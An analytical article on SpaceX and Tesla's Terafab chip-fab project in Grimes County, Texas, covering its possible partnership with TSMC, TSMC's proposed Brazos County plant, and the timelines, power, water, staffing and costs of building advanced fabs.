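SpaceX and Tesla have agreed on what SpaceX calls "a general framework" for developing Terafab. Each project, with its timetable and budget, needs a separate contract. SpaceX also warned investors that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project". The investment newsletter capefearadvisors points out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX did not file the framework with its prospectus. American rules require companies to file their important contracts, so SpaceX apparently did not consider the framework one of them.

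SpaceX would handle volume production, while Tesla runs a small research line in Austin. TeraFab AI, LLC, a subsidiary of SpaceX alone, is applying for tax relief in Grimes County.

Intel joined Terafab in April 2026. Zhang reports that SpaceX expects Intel to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware reported that month that Musk planned to use Intel's 14A process, a rival to TSMC's A14, with SpaceX managing the fabs. The Standard's *SpaceX targets in house GPUs* said it was unclear whether Intel or Terafab's developers would handle the process inside the plant.

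That question matters because neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever run an advanced fab. Tesla has started to hire people who have. In June it made Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel, director of Terafab. But SpaceX did not list Intel as a partner in its Texas tax applications, and capefearadvisors found no binding document that committed Intel to stay. Musk therefore had good reason to talk to TSMC even after he chose Intel's process.

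### The site and the cost

The site surrounds the Gibbons Creek Reservoir, about 20 miles east of Bryan and College Station, where a coal-fired power station operated until 2018. The power station's property covered about 6,000 acres, but a later owner sold it in parcels, so SpaceX's share may be smaller. Grimes County is about 40 miles north-west of central Houston, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*.

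News reports give very different costs for Terafab, mainly because they cover different amounts of building.

| Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $20 billion | March 2026 | The first version, near Austin |
| $55 billion | May 2026 | The "initial phases" in Grimes County |
| $119 billion | May 2026 | All phases in Grimes County |
| $5 billion | June 2026 | The minimum SpaceX agreed with the county to invest by the end of 2030 |
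| More than $16.8 billion | August 2026 | The first phase in Grimes County |

The $55 billion and $119 billion figures come from SpaceX's application for a county tax reduction, although some people attribute them to its prospectus. The $16.8 billion figure comes from the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), published on 6 August. Someone who saw only the May and August announcements might think the project had shrunk by more than two thirds.

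SpaceX's applications to the state suggest that it had not. They divide Terafab into four phases and forecast the taxable value of each one by year. According to capefearadvisors, the phases peak at $10.7 billion, $21.8 billion, $21.8 billion and $17.3 billion, which add up to $71.6 billion. If the $119 billion divides among the phases in the same proportions, the first phase would cost about $17.8 billion and the first two together about $54 billion:

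$$119 \times \frac{10.7}{71.6} \approx 17.8 \qquad\qquad 119 \times \frac{10.7 + 21.8}{71.6} \approx 54.0$$

Both results are close to the published figures, so $16.8 billion, $55 billion and $119 billion probably describe the same project after one, two and four phases. The match is only approximate because taxable value falls as machines age.

Terafab's first phase would cost less than the $22.6 billion that TSMC has budgeted for Brazos County, even though SpaceX wants to make and package both processors and memory. The first phase would therefore have less capacity for advanced chips than one large TSMC fab, unless SpaceX has found a much cheaper way to build.

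SpaceX has committed to much less than any of the larger totals. County commissioners approved its tax agreement four to one on 3 June, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. The agreement treats the $5 billion minimum as met once SpaceX reaches $4.5 billion. It also lets SpaceX cancel for any reason on 30 days' notice. Cancelling in July would have cost the company about $10 million.

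The job figures also vary. The governor announced 3,000 jobs, the county agreement requires 1,800 by the end of 2035, and the eight state tax applications promise only the legal minimum of ten jobs each. Staff who transfer from Musk's other companies count towards the county's 1,800.

Texas also gave SpaceX a $30 million grant from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which the state uses to win projects that might go elsewhere. Manufacturing Dive reports that the state called the grant "deal-closing", but it equals $10,000 per job and less than 0.2% of the first phase's cost. The school tax reductions in the state applications would be worth about 55 times as much, roughly $1.66 billion through 2046, if SpaceX builds all four phases.

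SpaceX planned to spend little of this money early. It forecast $40 million of taxable property on the site in 2026, $176 million in 2027 and $4.2 billion in 2028. The company could therefore still change the design or bring in a new partner at a fairly low cost.

### What Musk and Wei have said to each other

Analysts asked Wei about Terafab on TSMC's earnings call on 16 April, soon after Intel joined the project. Wei called Intel a "formidable competitor" but added that Intel and Tesla were both TSMC customers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026). He also said the foundry business had no shortcuts, since a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production. Musk replied that SpaceX and Tesla would always be major TSMC customers. Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist* reported him saying that he would not need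 Terafab if TSMC could keep up with his demand for chips.

By 3 October, the journalist Tim Culpan had reported in his newsletter that TSMC and Terafab were discussing a joint venture. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026), Musk's side was offering TSMC funding, part ownership and fixed purchase agreements. Musk confirmed the talks on X but played them down: "Just discussions, but something may come of it".

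On 7 October, Musk wrote that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC might at most sublease part of it. That rules out a joint venture run by TSMC, though Musk did not deny having offered one.

Wei's answer on the 15 October earnings call was TSMC's first public acknowledgement of the talks, according to *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026). He promised to share a "solid conclusion" if there was one, and his only condition was that "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

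**2 and 3 November.** Citing unnamed people in the chip supply chain, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that Musk had softened his position. *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says that Musk might reopen the talks and that TSMC could be mainly responsible for building and running a fab. The talks could also cover joint investment and advanced packaging. The division of ownership, investment and work was still undecided.

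Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, covered the same report in German and linked it to TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, of which TSMC owns 70% and three European chip companies own the rest. 金融界 (2026), in *马斯克被曝立场软化*, gave much the same account in Chinese. All this coverage seems to come from one set of anonymous sources, so it adds little confirmation. Suppliers might well hear about a change in who would order the machines, but are less likely to know what Musk has decided.

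The October statements are more reliable, but Musk and Wei were also bargaining in public. Musk benefits from appearing able to build without TSMC, and Wei benefits from appearing not to need Terafab.

### Why control matters to a foundry

SpaceX can buy many of the same machines as TSMC, and according to HardverFokusz.hu it has started ordering them, but it can't buy the process TSMC runs on them. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps, each with its own temperatures, gas flows, timings and corrections, which TSMC has worked out over years of production. TSMC keeps many of these settings as trade secrets because a patent would make them public. The people who run a fab see the settings every day, and they would still know them if the partnership ended.

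Running production also gives a company control over yield, the share of working chips. In a common simple model, yield depends on the area of the chip, *A*, and the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, *D*:

$$\text{yield} = e^{-AD}$$

A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres. In the model, about 45% of these chips would work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At 0.2, only about 20% would, and each working chip would cost more than twice as much to make. Manufacturers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but small lapses can still be expensive. If SpaceX ran the line and TSMC had promised the chips, TSMC would take the blame for defects it couldn't prevent.

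TSMC also promises to keep its customers' designs confidential. Tesla and SpaceX design AI chips themselves, so Nvidia or AMD would hardly want SpaceX staff handling their masks or test results. This problem would largely disappear if the fab made chips only for Musk's companies, but TSMC would then depend on them alone to keep an expensive fab busy.

All of this is harder because Intel's engineers could be working in the same complex. Even if they aren't, Terafab's first director came from Intel. TSMC is already suing Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who joined Intel. In the suit, filed in November 2025, TSMC alleges that he would probably pass on its trade secrets. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations.

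Chipmakers sometimes let others run their processes. Samsung licensed its 14-nanometre process to GlobalFoundries in 2014, and both companies then offered it to customers. But Samsung was trying to win customers from TSMC and gained from having a second supplier. TSMC leads the market and has little to gain by teaching a newcomer, so Wei's condition is probably more than a starting point for negotiation.

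Musk has strong reasons of his own to want control. He conceived Terafab to make his companies less dependent on outside fabs, and if TSMC ran the fab, it would decide how fast to expand and when to change processes. He also wants to build fabs differently. He has said he would like to be able to eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar in one, with sealed equipment keeping the wafers clean. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* joked that TSMC's management would not allow this.

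### The possible arrangements

Neither side has published any terms, so the entries on machines and risk in this table follow the usual form of such deals.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who runs production | Who carries most of the risk | Fits Musk's statement of 7 October? | Fits Wei's statement of 15 October? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC subleases and runs a separate building | Probably TSMC | TSMC | TSMC for machines and yield, SpaceX for the building | Yes, if TSMC runs only its own part | Yes, if "the fab" means that part |
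| TSMC licenses a process or gives advice | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX for money and yield, TSMC for its secrets | Mostly, though Musk mentioned only a sublease | No |
| TSMC runs a joint venture | The joint venture | TSMC | The owners, according to their shares | No | Yes |
| TSMC supplies chips from its own fabs | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC, unless the buyers guarantee orders | Yes | Yes |
| No new deal | SpaceX or Tesla | SpaceX, perhaps with Intel's help | SpaceX and Tesla | Yes | Yes |

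A licence looks least likely, because it would give Musk's companies the knowledge TSMC most wants to protect. Taiwan's government would also have to approve the transfer of an advanced process.

The easiest arrangement is for TSMC to supply chips from its own fabs, as it already does for Musk's companies. Those companies could pay in advance or promise to buy a fixed amount, and TSMC could use that promise to justify another fab. Musk would get more chips without gaining more control, and he would have to wait for them if TSMC's existing fabs were full.

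Without a new deal, Terafab depends on Intel's process, and the existing orders with TSMC presumably continue, so Intel's fortunes depend partly on these talks. 金融界 argues that a larger role for TSMC would leave much less room for Intel's technology. Terafab could run both processes in different buildings, but a chip designed for 14A would need a new physical design before TSMC could make it.

### Would a sublease satisfy both men?

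Taken literally, Musk's and Wei's statements are compatible. Musk claimed the right to build and run Terafab but allowed that TSMC might rent part of it. Wei was answering a question about any plant that came out of the talks, and he did not ask to run the whole complex. TSMC could run production in its own building while SpaceX ran everything else.

The first practical difficulty is the building. TSMC designs its fabs around its own process and copies what has worked before, but Musk has said his companies would construct it. TSMC would probably have to specify the clean rooms, floors and pipes itself, or rent only land and an empty shell.

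The buildings might also share power, water and gas supplies. The county agreement mentions gas-fired power stations on the site, so SpaceX could be TSMC's electricity supplier as well as its landlord and main customer. A power failure could ruin wafers even if TSMC ran its own building perfectly. TSMC could ask for a separate power connection and compensation after failures, but such terms would reduce Musk's control over the site.

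They would also have to agree on who could buy the chips. TSMC's other American customers want more capacity, and TSMC would normally sell them any that Musk's companies did not need. Terafab's current plan, however, reserves its output for Musk's companies. Fixed purchase agreements, like those in Culpan's report, would reduce the risk of idle machines, but TSMC would still have to spend money and engineers' time on a fab that made no chips for Apple or Nvidia.

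A sublease run by TSMC is therefore a compromise, and the only one in the table that puts TSMC inside Terafab without either man taking back what he said in October. The DIGITIMES report is some evidence that a sublease was not enough. According to 凤凰网科技, the new talks would go beyond renting out part of the complex, which suggests that at least one side wanted more. If that account is right, it is Musk who has changed his position, and a joint venture like the one in Dresden becomes more likely.

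### Are Terafab and TSMC's own Texas plant one plan?

Terafab and TSMC's proposed plant in Brazos County appear to be separate projects. On the October call, Wei discussed Terafab separately from his teams' evaluation of Texas. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary then applied for the Brazos County plant. A SpaceX subsidiary had already applied for Terafab, on different land and in different school districts.

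TSMC's application names Arizona as an alternative, which is stronger evidence because a building inside Terafab could not move there. The dates do not match either. TSMC would start production in Brazos County in 2031, while Musk is aiming for volume production at Terafab in the second half of 2028, a schedule he calls very aggressive.

Downing noted that the TSMC site was one county over from Terafab. That is a weak reason to suspect a joint project, because the same advantages could have attracted both companies. Both sites are close to Texas A&M's engineers and within reach of Houston. The Greater Brazos Partnership, a regional business group, publicly supported Terafab in August and offered to help with workers and infrastructure. The start-up Substrate had also chosen Brazos County for its chip plant, and nobody suggests that it was part of either project.

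The two plans could still affect each other. TSMC and SpaceX could compete for workers and share local suppliers. The Brazos County plan also helps Wei in the talks because it shows that TSMC can expand in Texas without Musk.

TSMC might also sell part of the Brazos County plant's output to Tesla and SpaceX in advance, which would fit what both men said in October. The application describes the plant's products so broadly that it neither supports nor rules out such a deal. An agreement like this would make Musk's companies customers of the plant, as they already are of TSMC in Taiwan, but would not make the plant part of Terafab.

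## How soon could a Texas plant make chips, and what would it need?

TSMC's application for Brazos County gives 2031 as the first year of production. That date is realistic, based on the company's record in Phoenix, if TSMC decides by about mid-2027. The most likely cause of delay is a shortage of crews to install the equipment, because SpaceX plans to build part of Terafab in the next county at the same time.

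### The stages of building a fab

Chipmakers rarely publish a full schedule, so the durations below are rough estimates for a large, advanced fab on empty land.

| Stage | Typical time | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, design and utility contracts | 6–18 months | Levelling the site, ordering slow-to-build machines |
| Foundations and building shell | 12–18 months | Power lines, water pipes, hiring |
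| Cleanroom and supply systems | 6–12 months | The last months of work on the shell |
| Installing the first production line | 6–12 months | Finishing other parts of the cleanroom |
| Trial wafers | 6–12 months | Installing more machines |
| Customer approval | 3–6 months | Later trial wafers |

Done one after another, these stages would take between just over three years and six and a half years. Overlapping them can save a year or more. Builders can seal the cleanroom at one end of a fab while others are still roofing the far end, and the first machines can run trial wafers while crews connect the rest.

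The later stages are harder to shorten. An advanced wafer takes three to four months to process, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see the effect on finished chips. Customers then run sample chips at high temperature for about 1,000 hours to look for early failures. They test even designs that TSMC already makes in Taiwan, because a new fab can introduce new faults.

Wei's rule is that a fab takes two to three years to build and one or two more to reach full output. This gives similar results for Texas, where a fab started in 2027 would reach full output between 2030 and 2032.

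### What happened in Phoenix

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, started building in April 2021, moved in the first machines in December 2022 and reached volume production in late 2024. That took about 54 months from the announcement and 43 from the start of construction. Texas Instruments also took about 43 months in Sherman, from breaking ground in May 2022 to starting production in December 2025, although its manufacturing process is much simpler.

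TSMC's Phoenix plant took nearly two years to get from its first machine to volume production. In July 2023 the company blamed delays on a shortage of skilled installers. It wanted to bring in about 500 experienced workers from Taiwan, but local building unions objected, and the two sides didn't settle the dispute until that December, when they agreed on training, safety and hiring. Getting permits had also been slow. Wei later said that Arizona had no suitable rules for such a plant, so TSMC paid experts $35 million to help write 18,000 of them. The fab still opened in 2024, the year TSMC had originally named.

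The second fab should go from receiving its first machines to production much faster. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first machines were due in the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and in the third fab in September 2027.

| | First machines | Volume production | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Phoenix fab | December 2022 | Late 2024 | Nearly two years |
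| Second Phoenix fab | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | Under a year |
| Brazos County | Mostly 2030 (budget) | 2031 (application) | About a year |

The time saved probably comes from crews that have done the job before and staff who already run the fab next door. Construction itself has not become faster. TSMC broke ground on the third fab in spring 2025, so construction will have taken well over two years by the time the machines arrive, compared with 20 months for the first fab. TSMC probably did not slow the work on purpose, since customers are asking for more chips, but building several fabs at once may have stretched its contractors.

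### Is 2031 realistic?

If TSMC decided in January 2027 and again took 54 months, production would start in July 2031. A decision in December 2027 would delay production to June 2032. But TSMC has already done some of the work that took up the 11 months between announcement and construction in Arizona, such as finding a site and preparing a budget. If construction started in 2027 and production followed 43 months later, as in Arizona, the plant would start making chips between August 2030 and July 2031.

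The budget allows about three years between groundbreaking and most of the equipment spending, which is plenty of time to construct the building. The schedule for equipment is tighter. If most of the machines arrive in 2030, TSMC would have to match the pace of its second Arizona fab to sell chips in 2031. At the pace of its first Arizona fab, production would start in 2032. TSMC could avoid that delay by installing a small first line in 2029, which the budget doesn't rule out.

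Terafab adds to the risk because it and TSMC could need cleanroom electricians, pipefitters and installers at the same time. The Texas Comptroller's recommendation for Terafab's second phase lists a construction period of 2029 to 2031. Musk's schedules often slip, and a delay to the first phase could free those workers for TSMC or push peak demand for them even closer to 2030.

Substrate's plan for nearby Bryan left a similar gap between construction and opening. The company told the state it would build through 2028 and open in 2030, according to CoStar.

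### Electricity and the Texas grid

TSMC told CNBC in 2024 that its first Phoenix fab needed 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, an average of about 119 megawatts. TSMC had planned that fab for 20,000 wafers a month. The $22.6 billion budget for Brazos County might buy capacity for up to 40,000 wafers a month. At 30,000, a reasonable middle assumption, scaling up the Phoenix figure gives about 180 megawatts. A 2-nanometre process has more steps and relies more on the machines that use the most power, which could raise the total by half, to about 270 megawatts.

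That is only about 0.3% of the main Texas grid's August 2023 peak demand of 85,500 megawatts. Supplying it at one site is harder, because the plant would need new substations and probably new high-voltage lines, and large transformers can take two to four years to arrive. TSMC would therefore have to reserve power at about the time it decided to build.

A Texas plant would also join a long queue for grid connections. By late 2025 developers had asked ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to connect more than 200,000 megawatts of large new loads, mostly data centres. Many of these projects will never be built, which makes it hard to plan power lines for the rest. *Data centers use lots of water and power* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reported in August that Texas officials did not know exactly how much water or power existing data centres used.

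A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, sets rules for new electricity customers that need 75 megawatts or more, so even a fairly small TSMC fab would fall under it. An applicant must pay for a study of how its project would affect the grid and show that it controls the site. It must also tell its utility if it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to withdraw this one. If TSMC were considering Sherman too, it might have to disclose that to the utility, though not to the public.

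The same law lets grid operators cut off large new users during an emergency, before they cut off homes. A fab can lose every wafer in process when its power fails. The law exempts industrial customers if an outage would be dangerous, and TSMC might qualify because fabs contain toxic gases. Otherwise it would need enough backup power to keep the plant running, which is far more expensive than the usual generators for safety systems.

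### Water

TSMC estimated that its first Phoenix fab would need about 4.7 million gallons of water a day. Scaling that figure the same way as electricity gives an estimate of 7 to 11 million gallons a day for Brazos County, before any recycling.

College Station had about 120,000 residents at the 2020 census. At a typical 130 gallons per person, the city would use about 16 million gallons a day, and a fab that recycled no water could need up to two thirds as much. If TSMC reached the 90% recycling rate it is aiming for in Phoenix, the fab would need about 1 million gallons of new water a day, or 4 to 7% of the city's use.

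The treatment equipment and the date it starts working therefore matter more than the size of the fab. In Phoenix, TSMC expects to finish its large water reclamation plant in 2028, more than three years after the first fab opened. A similar gap in Brazos County would come just as local wells began supplying a new industrial customer.

The Brazos River is the main alternative to wells. Even the high estimate of 11 million gallons a day is about 17 cubic feet a second, and the river usually carries more than a thousand past College Station. But much of this water already belongs to cities, farms and power stations downstream, and in a severe drought the flow can drop to a few hundred cubic feet a second. The Brazos is also unusually salty, because it picks up natural salt in West Texas. TSMC could remove the salt, but doing so would take more energy and leave brine to dispose of.

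TSMC has not said publicly which water source it would use. Residents have good reason to ask about wells in particular, as Darko did in early December, because the effects of heavy pumping on an aquifer can take years to appear and can continue long after the pumping stops.

### Engineers, technicians and lithography machines

The 2,000 permanent jobs TSMC forecasts equal about 4% of the chip workforce in Texas. The Texas Tribune, citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, reports more than 47,000 workers at 57 sites. The Texas Economic Development & Tourism Office's *Where the chip was born, the future is already building* (2025) puts the total at more than 51,500. The two sources probably define the industry differently. On either count, Texas has enough chip workers for TSMC to recruit from, though few of them have run a 2-nanometre process.

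Workers at Samsung's plant in Taylor, roughly 85 miles from College Station, are the best match because Samsung also intends to make 2-nanometre chips there. For the same reason, Samsung will try hard to keep them. Texas Instruments employs people in Sherman who know how to run a large cleanroom, but its analogue chips don't need the most advanced lithography, and Sherman is too far from College Station to commute.

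Texas A&M would be TSMC's main local source of new graduates. Its engineering college has more than 20,000 students, and its Semiconductor Institute is building a research and training facility on the RELLIS campus in Bryan. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a completion date of January 2028, early enough to train workers for a plant that would need them from about 2029. Construction Dive reports that the university already works with Samsung and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, so TSMC would be competing with them for students.

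University training can't replace time in a working fab. TSMC sent many of its first Arizona engineers to Taiwan for a year or more, and in 2024 about half of the 2,200 people at the Phoenix site still came from Taiwan. TSMC could train new Texas staff in Phoenix, which would be quicker and easier for families than training in Taiwan, but it would have to take experienced people away from the Arizona expansion to teach them.

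Suppliers would be less of a problem than they were in Arizona. Two makers of chipmaking chemicals are expanding in Killeen, about 100 miles from College Station, according to the Texas Economic Development & Tourism Office. Applied Materials and other equipment companies also build machines in the state.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of an advanced chip. TSMC doesn't publish how many layers of N2 need one. Assuming 25 per wafer, a fab making 30,000 wafers a month would need 750,000 exposures. A machine that averages 120 wafers an hour and works 80% of the time makes about 69,000 a month:

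$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 25}{69{,}000} \approx 11 \text{ machines}$$

Eleven EUV machines at about $220 million each would cost $2.4 billion, or 17% of the equipment budget. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and has been increasing production, so TSMC could get 11 by 2030 if it ordered a year or two ahead. A newer process than N2 might also need some High-NA EUV machines, which cost well over $300 million each.

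### How many AI chips could the plant make?

About 64 large AI processor dies fit on a wafer. If 40 work well enough to sell and each accelerator contains two, as many current ones do, a wafer yields 20 accelerators. At 30,000 wafers a month, the plant could supply:

$$30{,}000 \times 20 \times 12 = 7.2 \text{ million accelerators a year}$$

This figure is an upper limit because it assumes every wafer carries AI processors. TSMC's application also mentions mobile devices, and phone chips could take much of the output. If AI processors got a third of the wafers, the figure would fall to 2.4 million. Either figure would halve if each accelerator used four large dies instead of two.

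TSMC does not publish its capacity by node. Outside estimates are around 100,000 wafers a month for N2 and 150,000 for N3 by the end of 2026. The table compares three possible Texas plant sizes with the combined total of 250,000.

| Wafers a month in Texas | Accelerators a year, at most | Share of estimated 2026 N2 and N3 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.8 million | 8% |
| 30,000 | 7.2 million | 12% |
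| 40,000 | 9.6 million | 16% |

By 2031 the share would be much smaller, since TSMC is adding fabs in three countries. If TSMC doubled its advanced capacity by then, a plant making 30,000 wafers a month would contribute about 6% of the total. One Texas fab would help TSMC's customers but could hardly change the balance between supply and demand by itself.

### Too late for the present shortage

TSMC has almost no spare capacity now. S&P Global (2026) reported that TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter. Wei expected in April that supply would stay tight for about three years, but a Texas fab that opened in 2031 would probably not reach full output until 2032 or 2033.

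TSMC is therefore relying on quicker measures. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists a new N3 fab in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and a second Japanese fab that should make N3 chips in 2028. TSMC is also converting machines in Taiwan from its 5-nanometre process to N3. This adds N3 capacity without a new building but leaves less for customers still using the older process.

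Even after 2031, wafers from Texas would have to be packaged into AI processors elsewhere, because the Brazos County application doesn't cover packaging. If about 16 accelerators fit on each wafer-sized sheet of interposers, the 600,000 accelerators in a month's maximum output would need 37,500 sheets. The plant's output could therefore require more of these sheets than chip wafers. By then, TSMC and the packaging company Amkor should both have packaging plants running in Arizona, and wafers can get there by lorry or plane in a day or two. The processors also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which come from South Korea. A shortage of memory or packaging would leave working Texas dies in storage.

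### If demand falls before the plant opens

TSMC has to make its first decision about Texas before it can know who will use the plant. The company says it now starts working with customers on new technology at least two to three years in advance, according to a passage transcribed by SemiWiki, a chip industry site. For production in 2031, that work would start in 2028 or 2029, after construction begins. TSMC's forecasts for AI demand may be well informed, but they can't yet be based on firm orders for 2031.

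When an analyst asked in January whether demand for AI was real, Wei said he was very nervous about it too, and that careless spending on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. Steve Putna, who directs Texas A&M's Semiconductor Institute, told The Texas Tribune in July that overbuilding was "always a risk", though he thought demand was strong enough to justify the boom. His institute trains people for the industry, so he has a stake in its growth.

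A full fab spreads its fixed costs over many wafers. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists higher capacity use as one reason gross margin rose 2.8 percentage points that quarter. When orders fall, each wafer carries more of the fixed costs. TSMC writes off its machines over about five years, so $14 billion of equipment would cost about $2.8 billion a year, whether it was busy or idle. The building and its systems last longer, so the remaining $8.6 billion, spread over 20 years, would add about $0.4 billion a year.

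TSMC can limit these losses by building the shell first and postponing the machines, most of which the Brazos County budget schedules for 2030. But it would have to decide on the EUV machines by 2028 or 2029, when it would need to order them. Cancelling an order after that could mean paying a penalty or losing its place in ASML's queue. TSMC could still send the machines to another fab, unless the slump had hit all its sites at once.

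SpaceX has built a similar option into Terafab. In its application for the third phase, Terafab AI says that each phase can make chips on its own and that it will decide on the next phase only after finishing the one before. TSMC could do the same with the rest of its 3,232 acres.

TSMC can also change which chips a fab will make while the building is still a shell without machines. In 2021 TSMC announced a fab in the Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung for 7- and 28-nanometre chips. Demand for 7-nanometre chips weakened the following year, so TSMC postponed that part of the plan and later switched the site to N2. In late 2025 Kaohsiung became one of the first places to make N2 chips in volume.
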